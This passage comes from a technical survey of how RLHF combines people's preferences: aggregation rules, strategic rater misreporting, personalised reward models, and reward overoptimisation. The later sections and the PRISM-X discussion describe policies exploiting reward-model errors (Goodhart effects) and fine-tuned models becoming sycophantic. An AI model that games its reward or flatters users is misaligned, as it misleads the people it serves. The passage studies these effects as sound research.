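A basic requirement for any rule is unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one should score higher. The Borda count satisfies unanimity when every response can have its own score. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that unanimity can fail for a broad family of losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This is the case when developers train only the last layer of a reward model.

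Four replies with made-up features illustrate the problem. Suppose that 75% of people gain 1 for each unit of detail, while the other 25% lose 1. Everyone gains 0.5 for each unit of courtesy, and everyone always picks the reply they prefer. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best linear fit gives these scores:

| Reply | Detail | Courtesy | Fitted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
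| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 1.35 |

Everybody prefers reply 2 to reply 1 because it is slightly more courteous and otherwise identical, but reply 2 scores lower. This happens because reply 4 has ten times as much detail as reply 3 but beats it only 75% of the time. A weight on detail that suits the other replies would give reply 4 far too high a score, and only a negative weight on courtesy (−0.63) can offset this. The unanimous comparison barely affects the fit because its two replies differ by just 0.1 in courtesy.

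In the example, the method also violates a second axiom, pairwise majority consistency. This axiom requires the method to find a reward that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one of the permitted form exists. Giving detail a weight of 1 and courtesy a weight of 0.5 would agree with every majority here.

Hollender and Kraiczy later found that unanimity can also fail for richer kinds of reward model. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that suitable weights on the comparisons in the Bradley-Terry loss can restore both axioms. Developers usually train a large reward model's features as well, which lets the model separate replies that fixed features would tie together. These results therefore don't show how often large reward models violate unanimity.

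### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives up average utility as the target. It learns a reward $r_g$ for each group of people and maximises the reward of whichever group does worst. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big].$$

One anonymous comparison per person isn't enough to tell whether people are generally indifferent or evenly split between strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person are enough, under mild conditions on how preferences vary.

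In the 70/30 example, let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes A, and suppose the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The majority gets $p$ and the minority gets $-10p$. The worst-off group does best at $p=0$, so MaxMin-RLHF rejects A and avoids the average loss of 2.3 that would result from always writing it.

If the signs are reversed, 70% of people lose 1 from A and 30% gain 10, so A is better by 2.3 on average. But the majority gets $-p$, so MaxMin-RLHF again sets $p=0$ and gives up the whole gain. It would do the same if the majority lost only 0.01 and the minority gained 1,000.

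Both answers depend on setting the alternative's reward to 0, which comparisons alone can't justify, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged. Suppose we add 12 to the minority's rewards in the original example, so that it values the alternative at 12 and A at 2, while the majority still values them at 0 and 1. The minority still loses 10 from A, but the lowest value under A is now 1 and the lowest under the alternative is 0. MaxMin-RLHF would therefore choose A.

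A floor on each person's or group's welfare is less drastic. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) maximise average utility on condition that nobody falls below a chosen level. In the reversed example, a floor of −0.5 would let the policy write A half the time, for an average gain of 1.15. The method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Setting the floor as high as possible gives max-min protection.

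The researchers tried this on the preferences of 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons between language model responses. Ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare both left some people worse off than random choice between responses would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare somewhat, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The researchers calculated these results from fitted preferences and did not measure how satisfied users were.

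### When people misreport their preferences

So far, we have assumed that people answer honestly, but Borda count can reward them for exaggerating how bad their favorite's main rival is. In the cycle example, Borda count picks C, with B close behind. Suppose that 12 of the 35 people who rank the replies B, C, A falsely claim to prefer A to C. The average win rate of C falls from 57.5% to 51.5% while B stays at 52.5%, so the liars get their first choice, B.

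Exaggeration can also work with only two replies, because under the Bradley-Terry model, consistent choices imply strong preferences. Suppose nine raters are indifferent between a warm reply and a blunt one, and a tenth mildly prefers the warm one and would normally choose it 73% of the time. The pooled rate for the warm reply is then 52.3%. If the tenth rater always chooses the warm reply, the pooled rate rises to 55%. With τ = 0.05 and a reference policy that writes both replies equally often, this increases the share of warm replies from 86% to 98%.

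Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model of pooled RLHF, a rater always gains by overstating the strength of their preferences, and gains more the more they overstate it. It is debatable whether the tenth rater has lied, since they always picked the reply they preferred. The paper also shows that if every rater did this, exaggeration would no longer help, provided that the policy reproduces the fitted choice rates and isn't optimised further. But then the choices would no longer reveal how strongly anyone felt.

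A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor an existing method for maximising average utility is strategyproof. In the paper's worst case for the second method, one dishonest rater reduces average utility from nearly the maximum to almost nothing. The rater does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone but moves the policy in the direction the rater wants.

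Fully preventing raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility, which is 10% with ten raters. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. Average utility can then be low because everyone else wants the opposite of what that rater wants, or because both options are nearly worthless.

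#### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights on the features separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters value warmth at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 3. If the last rater claims 30 instead, the mean jumps from 1.1 to 6.5, but the median stays at 0.8. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, the method chooses the policy whose worst result across the plausible medians is best.

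With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The shortfall in average utility is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and terms for how well each rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. More raters make the first term smaller and the second larger. Doubling the number of raters without increasing the second term takes four times as many comparisons from each of them.

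The guarantee assumes linear rewards and a policy that can adjust each feature independently of the others. For the method to approach the best average utility, the median preference also has to approach the mean. In the 70/30 example it doesn't, because the median person gains 1 from A while the mean is −2.3. The size of the minority's losses doesn't affect the median, whether those losses are exaggerated or real.

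#### Choosing a person at random

Random dictatorship doesn't require estimating how strongly people feel. For each question, the system picks a person at random and gives the answer that person would want. A person's report matters only when they are picked, so they can't gain by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the average result, or come arbitrarily close to it, without picking anyone at random.

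They also prove that the loss in average utility has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a few people care strongly and a large majority mildly wants the opposite. In the 70/30 example, random dictatorship would write A 70% of the time, for an average utility of −1.61. The losses on four real datasets were more moderate:

| Preferences over | Average gap between majority and minority | Average utility lost |
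|---|---:|---:|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A gap of 0.60 corresponds to an average split of 80 to 20, so the method lost less where people agreed more. The food data came from only 19 people, so that row is the least certain.

These percentages compare random dictatorship with an ideal policy that uses everyone's true utilities, not with RLHF. In the same model, ordinary RLHF gives the same result on average as following a randomly chosen rater on each question, so once people choose consistently, RLHF loses about as much as random dictatorship does.

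The practical danger of raters misreporting their preferences depends on who the raters are. Crowdworkers who never use the finished system have little reason to misreport, but an organised group that wants to change how an assistant discusses its cause has an obvious reason to do so.

### What a different rule can correct

Standard RLHF, Nash learning, the sign estimator and the median all wrongly choose A in the 70/30 example and wrongly reject it when the signs are reversed. MaxMin-RLHF rejects A both times, so it is right only in the first case. Averaging the group rewards that MaxMin-RLHF learns would be right in both cases, because the averages would be −2.3 and +2.3. The improvement comes from knowing which choices belong to the same group, and a developer with that information can still aim for the highest average.

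Averaging brings back the incentive to exaggerate and needs rewards on a common scale. It also needs accurate estimates of strong preferences, which are hard to get directly. Someone who would lose 10 from A chooses it about once in 22,000 comparisons, so developers would have to infer the size of the loss from milder choices. Halpern and colleagues describe how developers could also get information by asking people to pick the best of three responses or by recording how long they take to decide.

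Better data about who chose what doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose a contract summary omits a penalty clause. For every reader, it is 1 unit worse than a complete summary but seems 1 unit better because it is shorter and clearer. Each group's fitted reward is then higher for the incomplete summary, and so are the average, the median and the lowest of those rewards. The incomplete summary also wins 73% of comparisons, so Borda count, Nash learning and the sign estimator choose it too. Random dictatorship also chooses it, because every reader thinks it is better. Any rule that satisfies unanimity must choose it, because the rule has only people's apparent preferences to work with.

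If 70% of people make the mistake and 30% notice the missing clause, some rules could favour the better summary. MaxMin-RLHF might do so if developers had placed the 30% in a separate group and that group's fitted loss were large enough. But under the same conditions, it might also favour the worse summary if the 30% were mistaken.

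## Predicting the preferences of people outside the data

Most people who use an AI model never rated any responses for it. Whichever rule developers use to combine the raters' preferences, the reward model still has to predict what these users would choose. Developers can use the same pooled reward for every user, or they can adapt it using what they know about each one.

### Three tests of generalisation

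To test a reward model, researchers hold back some of the comparisons and check how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. The result depends on which comparisons they hold back. If they choose comparisons at random, the same raters appear in training and in the test, so the test covers new responses but not new people. If they hold back everything from certain raters, the test covers new people from the same population. To test the model on a new population, they have to hold back all the data from a country or language, or recruit people from one that the data didn't include.

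A preference model that does well on one test may do poorly on another. A model that has learned Ana's taste for warm replies may predict her next choice well, but it has no data on Ben, who has never rated anything. A pooled model may predict Ana's and Ben's choices equally well if both are American office workers, and still be wrong about what people in India find helpful.

Tests on new people also differ in how many comparisons the model gets from each person beforehand. If it gets none, it has to rely on the pooled preferences or on the person's background. An accuracy figure for new people is hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons the model had.

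### Two datasets that identify the rater

Researchers can test how well a model predicts new people's preferences only if the data record which comparisons came from the same person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a survey in which the participant described their background and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Participants then wrote their own prompts and rated up to four models' responses on a sliding scale. The researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. The sample leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

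Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Community Alignment, which covers fewer countries but has far more data per person:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
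| Prompts with at least 10 raters | 0 | 2,582 |

People in PRISM disagreed a great deal. The most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite when shown with three others. Some of this variation comes from the topics, because participants wrote different prompts. But preferences still differed within groups of people who had asked the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists.

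Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries. Participants chose among four replies to everyday prompts, and the researchers had selected three of the replies to express different values. The contrasts included secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic or physical security. Every country had substantial numbers of people on each side of both contrasts.

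### When the raters differ from the users

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate what happens when one group chooses a model for another. They drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model they rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. Drawing only men generally led to a worse choice for the whole population than drawing 100 people of all genders. Drawing only white people led to a slightly better choice for the population as a whole but a worse one for people who weren't white, a loss that an average over the whole population would not have shown.

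A broader sample of raters may still not be enough, because people can only choose among the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models the survey's questions and found that their English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none expressing concern for security. Someone who wanted a religious reply to a question about grief would often have had to choose among four secular ones, so even an accurate record of their choice would not show the preference that mattered most to them.

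Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a single model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tested whether training could steer a model towards each kind of value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses beat the untrained model only about half the time, but those fine-tuned on the more varied responses won around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so this experiment shows what models can learn from the data, not whether real users were more satisfied.

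### What a person's background reveals

People's backgrounds predict some differences in their preferences. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by region, LLaMA-7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven among those from Africa. However, rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied widely, so chance may explain part of these shifts.

Knowing someone's group may still leave a lot of doubt about their individual preferences. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians about special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups. Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment, so knowing only that someone was Malaysian was almost useless for predicting their answer. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, so a guess based on ethnicity would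 be wrong for about one in four of them, even on a question directly about ethnicity. Ethnicity would probably be a worse guide to preferences unrelated to it, such as whether someone likes a warm reply.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by inviting 530 PRISM participants back after two years. They put some participants' age, gender, employment and other traits into a model's instructions. Participants rated this model 52 out of 100 on average, roughly 7 points below a generic model with no information about them. A model with a richer profile, which also summarised the person's earlier conversations and choices, averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. This shows that just telling a model who someone is can make its replies worse. It doesn't prove that background is uninformative, because the models with profiles wrote shorter replies, which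 explains much of their disadvantage.

### Fitting a reward model to one person

A person's own choices are more direct evidence of their preferences. Several methods learn a structure from the comparisons made by everyone in the data, then use a few comparisons from a new person to find where they fit.

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). The method represents a person's tastes as a short list of unobserved numbers, $z$. One network, the encoder, takes a few of the person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the same reply can score differently for different people. Developers train both networks together to predict people's choices, with a penalty that keeps each person's distribution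 close to a shared bell curve. For a new person, developers run the encoder on that person's comparisons without training either network further.

Another approach uses the same features for everyone but gives each person their own weights. Barreto and colleagues develop it in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), and LoRe, which Bose and colleagues proposed the same year, is closely related. Person $i$'s reward is

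$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $\phi_k$ is how much of feature $k$ the response has, and $w_{i,k}$ is how much the person values it. A network learns the features from everyone's comparisons, so they don't come with names, but two of them might correspond to warmth and directness.

Suppose the warm reply to the nervous speaker has one more unit of warmth than the blunt reply and one less of directness. If Ana's weights are 1.5 for warmth and 0.5 for directness, the warm reply scores 1 point higher for her, and she chooses it 73% of the time. If Ben's weights are 0.2 and 2.2, it scores 2 points lower for him, and he chooses it 12% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of their choices gives a rate of 43%, so a single model would score the warm reply 0.30 points lower for both. This would reverse Ana's preference and greatly understate Ben's.

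To add a new person, developers keep the features fixed and estimate only that person's weights with an ordinary logistic regression. This works only if the comparisons vary enough. If Ana compared only these two replies, however many times, developers could learn that her weights differ by 1 but not what the weights are.

PAL, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses prototypes instead. Each prototype represents an ideal response, and a person's own ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes. The model predicts that people tend to choose the response closer to their ideal. PAL can therefore represent someone who likes some warmth but finds too much annoying, which a fixed weight on warmth can't do.

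In the simplest version, everyone belongs to one prototype. Suppose 90% of people choose warm replies over blunt ones nine times out of ten, and the other 10% do so one time out of ten. A new person who chooses a blunt reply once is equally likely to belong to either group, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. If they choose a blunt reply again, the odds are 9 to 1 that they belong to the smaller group. Two comparisons can be enough because the model has already learned which kinds of people exist.

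The training data also limit how well all of these methods work on new populations. If the data contain no religious replies, nothing in training leads the model to learn a feature or prototype for them, and a religious person's comparisons can't add one later.

### Accuracy on unseen people

A model fitted to many people's pooled choices predicts the choices of people outside its training data moderately well. *PEBS* (2026) reports a 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants and tested on 278 others. Without any information about them, it scored the response they chose higher in 64% of pairs. A model with half a billion parameters did only about three percentage points worse, so a larger model might not help much.

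Some of the remaining 36% comes from differences in taste, but some must come from inconsistent choices that no model could predict. When the returning PRISM participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time.

Personalised models have not raised accuracy dramatically. *P-GenRM* (2026) compares several of them on PersonalRewardBench, which draws on PRISM and on conversations from Arena. The paper's own model, which also uses information from similar users, had the highest accuracy averaged across types of user, at 65.2%, outperforming models that included variational preference learning and PAL. The 64% above comes from a different test, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the benefit of personalisation.

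*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests whether models can identify which response suits a particular person. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. A Bradley-Terry model fine-tuned for the task scored 58–61%. An existing general-purpose reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 66–75% and did better than its 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

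The amount of data a new person must provide is a practical obstacle. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains on half the people in a dataset and adapts to each of the others from a limited number of labels. For summaries of Reddit posts, it uses 50 comparisons per new person, more than twice what the median PRISM participant provided. The Reddit dataset has only 40 people, so the test covers 20 new ones.

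### A test with returning participants

Researchers often test personalisation on language models that simulate users. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues instead had real people talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned by DPO on PRISM ratings. One pooled everyone's ratings, while the other also learned personal weights on shared components, much like the feature weights above.

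| Model | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned with personal weights | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The pooled model achieved about three-quarters of the personalised model's improvement in ratings. Personal weights added about 1.5 points out of 100, and after full conversations people didn't rank the personalised model first significantly more often than the pooled one. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer replies, which people tended to prefer. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model still beat the generic one, but the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

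The experiment tested the method on new conversations with people whose ratings were already in the training data. A new user would get a generic set of weights, so the extra 1.5 points are weak evidence of how well the method works for new users.

The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant from their profile. Even when given the participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite of the four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet the simulated users' average rankings were close to the human ones. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for comparing methods on average, but they provide weak evidence that a method suits individuals.

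### One policy for overlapping groups

Fitting a reward model to each person takes several comparisons from that person. Brodkey and colleagues need only one per person, because their method adapts the policy to groups. Developers name the groups in advance, for example women, people aged 45 and over, and everyone. If the groups didn't overlap, developers could run Nash learning separately in each. But a woman of 50 belongs to all three, and the system has to choose one distribution of responses for her. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups could require 32 policies for five groups and over a million for 20, most of them trained on data from very few people.

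Groupwise learning from human feedback keeps a distribution over responses and a weight for each group. When a new person arrives, the algorithm mixes the distributions of all the groups they belong to, giving more influence to groups with higher weights. In the more efficient version, the person compares a response drawn from this mixture with another response picked at random. The algorithm then shifts the distribution of each of their groups towards the winner. It also raises a group's weight if that group's distribution gave the winner a higher probability than the mixture did, and lowers the weight if it gave a lower one. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round, so a new user needs to provide only their group memberships.

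With enough comparisons, no fixed distribution of responses can beat this policy by more than a small margin among the members of any named group. Brodkey and colleagues then apply the inequality from Gölz and colleagues within each group, so every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, a distortion of at most 2.53 at β = 5. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the original factor in the worst case.

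The amount of data matters a great deal. For a group that makes up a share $p$ of the population, the margin after $T$ comparisons is at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{C}{Tp}}+\frac{8C}{Tp}.$$

The number $C$ depends on the number of responses, the KL limit and the required confidence, and grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. In Brodkey and colleagues' simulation with coffee ratings, which has four options and six overlapping groups, $C$ is about 28 at 95% confidence. After 3,000 comparisons, the formula allows a margin of about 2.6 for a group that makes up 14% of people. A margin can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. Lowering the allowed margin to 0.1, which corresponds to losing 55 to 45, would take about 1.35 million comparisons.

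The method worked much better in the coffee simulation than this bound suggests. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. This means the group got roughly 93% of what it could have got from its own best fixed mix of coffees, compared with 78% under Nash learning. The population as a whole did no worse.

Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Pooled Nash learning therefore left the worst-off group with a worse result than no training did, and groupwise learning was only slightly better than no training. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment after exploring the data, and selected some because their preferences differed from the average. The main result assumes that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. With noisier choices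 (β = 4), the figures were similar, 1.09 and 1.27.

Developers have to name the right groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If people who want blunt advice are spread evenly across ages and genders, the majority in every age or gender group will prefer warm replies, and the policy will give everyone mostly warm replies.

### When other people's choices help

If someone chooses the warm reply over the blunt one 73% of the time, there is about a one in eight chance that they will choose the blunt one in most of their first five comparisons. A model fitted only to those five would then get their preference backwards. Using other people's choices as well reduces such errors, but how much depends on whose choices the model uses.

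A common approach is shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average. *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) uses the data to set the strength of that pull. If people differ little, the average gets a lot of weight.

In a population where 99% of people choose warm replies 90% of the time and the other 1% choose them 10% of the time, the average rate is 89%. Because people differ so little overall, the best-fitting amount of shrinkage gives this average as much weight as about 14 comparisons. Dana belongs to the majority but happens to choose the blunt reply in two of her first four comparisons. Her own record gives a rate of 50%, and shrinkage raises the estimate to 81%, much closer to her true rate of 90%. Omar belongs to the minority and chooses the blunt reply in all four of his comparisons. Shrinkage raises his estimate from 0% to 70%, although his true rate is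 10%.

A model with a prototype for each group would put Dana at 89% and Omar at 11%. It also uses other people's choices, but it compares Omar with people who choose as he does. It must first identify the smaller group, which may be difficult when only one person in 100 belongs to it. Simple shrinkage becomes less harmful as the minority grows. If 10% of people were like Omar, the average would get the weight of only 1.6 comparisons, and his estimate would fall to 23%.

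Group membership can hide individual differences in a similar way. Under groupwise learning, people with the same memberships get the same distribution of responses, whatever they want individually. In the Malaysian survey, a policy that gave all Malay users the majority's view on Bumiputera privileges would misjudge about a quarter of them. Participants in *PRISM-X* also found it less acceptable for methods to infer their preferences from things like demographics or chat history (an average of 53 out of 100) than to use preferences they had stated or ratings they had given (74).

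### Learning a person's mistakes

A model that predicts a person's choices more accurately also reproduces their mistakes more accurately. Suppose 30% of readers consistently prefer a contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause, because they skim and it reads more smoothly. The other 70% notice the omission and choose the complete summary. A pooled reward model scores the complete summary higher for everyone, which protects the 30% from their mistake. A personalised model learns that those readers choose the incomplete summary and gives it to them.

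The pooled model would predict 70% of choices correctly and the personalised one 100%. The scores would be the same if the two summaries were equally accurate and 30% of readers preferred the shorter one, and then the personalised model really would be better. None of the accuracy figures above can distinguish these cases, because they all measure agreement with what people chose.

Flattery is a likely example. Both fine-tuned models in *PRISM-X* were more sycophantic than the models without fine-tuning, and people rated sycophantic replies higher. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the responses people chose in the English part of Community Alignment were hardly more agreeable than those they rejected. Developers could limit the risk by letting personal weights affect tone and length but not factual accuracy, though they would then have to decide which features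 are matters of taste.

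## What optimisation does to errors in the reward

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder a policy searches for high scores, the more the overrated responses matter.

### Choosing the best of 100

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each response has a true quality $q$ and an error $e$, and its score is $q+e$. The quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Given two random responses, this reward model gives the better one the higher score 75% of the time.

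The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so the response that the system keeps has an average score of √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of this, about 1.77, even though the error averages zero over all responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent Gaussian errors. The share of a high score that comes from quality is

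$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the error's variance fell to 0.25, the highest-scoring of 100 responses would have an average quality of 2.24. With a perfect reward model, the average would be 2.51.

In this example, searching through more responses keeps improving the winner, even though the score overstates its quality by a growing amount. With 10,000 responses, the winner has an average quality of 2.72 and an average error of 2.72.

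Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. They assume only that the errors average zero for each prompt and that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$. The expected overstatement of the winner's quality is then at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, and its expected shortfall from the best response in the sample is at most twice that. For $n=100$ and $v=1$, these limits are 3.03 and 6.07. The second limit is too loose to guarantee that the winner is better than a random response, because the best of the 100 has an average quality of only 2.51.

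The limits also apply when the search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors stay as small and balanced as before. This is hard to ensure in reinforcement learning, because it steers the policy towards whatever scored well.

### When more search lowers quality

When a reward model makes rare but very large errors, choosing from more responses can give a worse result. Suppose that the model scores 999 responses in 1,000 correctly but adds 10 points to the remaining one, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average quality of 2.27, because most samples of that size contain no overrated response. The highest-scoring of 1,000 averages only 1.37, because most samples now contain at least one overrated response, and the highest score then always goes to an overrated response.

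With 10,000 responses, quality recovers slightly to about 1.5. A sample of this size contains about ten overrated responses, all with the same 10-point bonus, so the search selects the best of those ten. If the errors could be arbitrarily large, a wider search could keep finding bigger ones and wouldn't return to selecting for quality.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of quality, responses above a very high score are on average no better than ordinary ones. Almost all of them reached that score through error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

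Quality can also fall without heavy tails if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses without error, but for responses with a quality between −1 and 1, its errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality.

If a system keeps only responses that score above a threshold, their average quality is about 0.74 with a threshold of 1, but only 0.34 with a threshold of 3. Very few responses are good enough to deserve a score of 3, whereas many mediocre ones reach it because the reward model overrates them. The paper says that average quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. With these numbers it tends to 1, because the mediocre responses that pass a very high threshold come from the top of the mediocre range. Either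 way, the average stops improving, although excellent responses exist and the reward model scores them correctly.

### Which traits training spreads

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the whole policy instead of selecting one response from a sample. Let $\lambda = 1/\tau$, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. For one prompt, the earlier formula for the best policy then becomes

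$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{\lambda r(y')}}.$$

Let $f(y)$ measure any trait of a response, such as its length or whether it opens with sympathy. The trait's average under this policy is $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]=\sum_y \pi_\lambda(y)f(y)$. To see how this average changes with λ, differentiate the fraction. The numerator contributes an extra factor of $r(y)$, and the denominator subtracts the average reward, which gives

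$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f\,r]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f,r).$$

As developers relax the penalty, a trait spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward across the responses the policy currently writes. This holds whether the reward model responds to the trait itself or to something that tends to accompany it.

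Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's replies open with sympathy, and that the reward model gives all replies the same score except for a mistaken 0.5-point bonus for these openings. The covariance between reward and opening with sympathy is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so the share of sympathetic openings at first rises by 8 percentage points per unit of λ. The share reaches 29% at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 10. A small bonus for flattery would make sycophantic replies more common in the same way.

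The rule also shows when true quality falls. If the reward is quality plus error, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,r)=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(q)+\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,e).$$

Quality falls when errors favour worse responses strongly enough to make this sum negative. In the best-of-100 example, the errors stay independent of quality at every λ, so quality rises however weak the penalty is.

A reward model that learned to prefer longer replies can keep rewarding length even when extra length makes replies worse. Suppose that length $x$, suitably scaled, follows a standard normal distribution across the reference policy's replies, and that the reward is $x$ while true quality is $x-x^2/4$. More length improves a reply up to $x=2$ and harms it beyond that. Only about 2% of the reference policy's replies are longer than 2, and the correlation between reward and quality across all its replies is 0.94,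 so comparisons between them would show little sign of the problem.

The best policy at each λ writes replies with an average length of λ:

| λ | Increase in average reward | Change in average quality | KL divergence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.25 | 12.5 |

The covariance between quality and reward is $1-\lambda/2$. It starts at 1, reaches zero at λ = 2 and is negative from then on. The average reward keeps rising at the same pace throughout, so it doesn't show when the covariance becomes negative.

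### Measuring overoptimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

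The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ differ between the curves and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures the early improvement and $b$ the later damage. The first curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. The length example has the same shape, with $a\approx1.41$ and $b=0.5$. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000.

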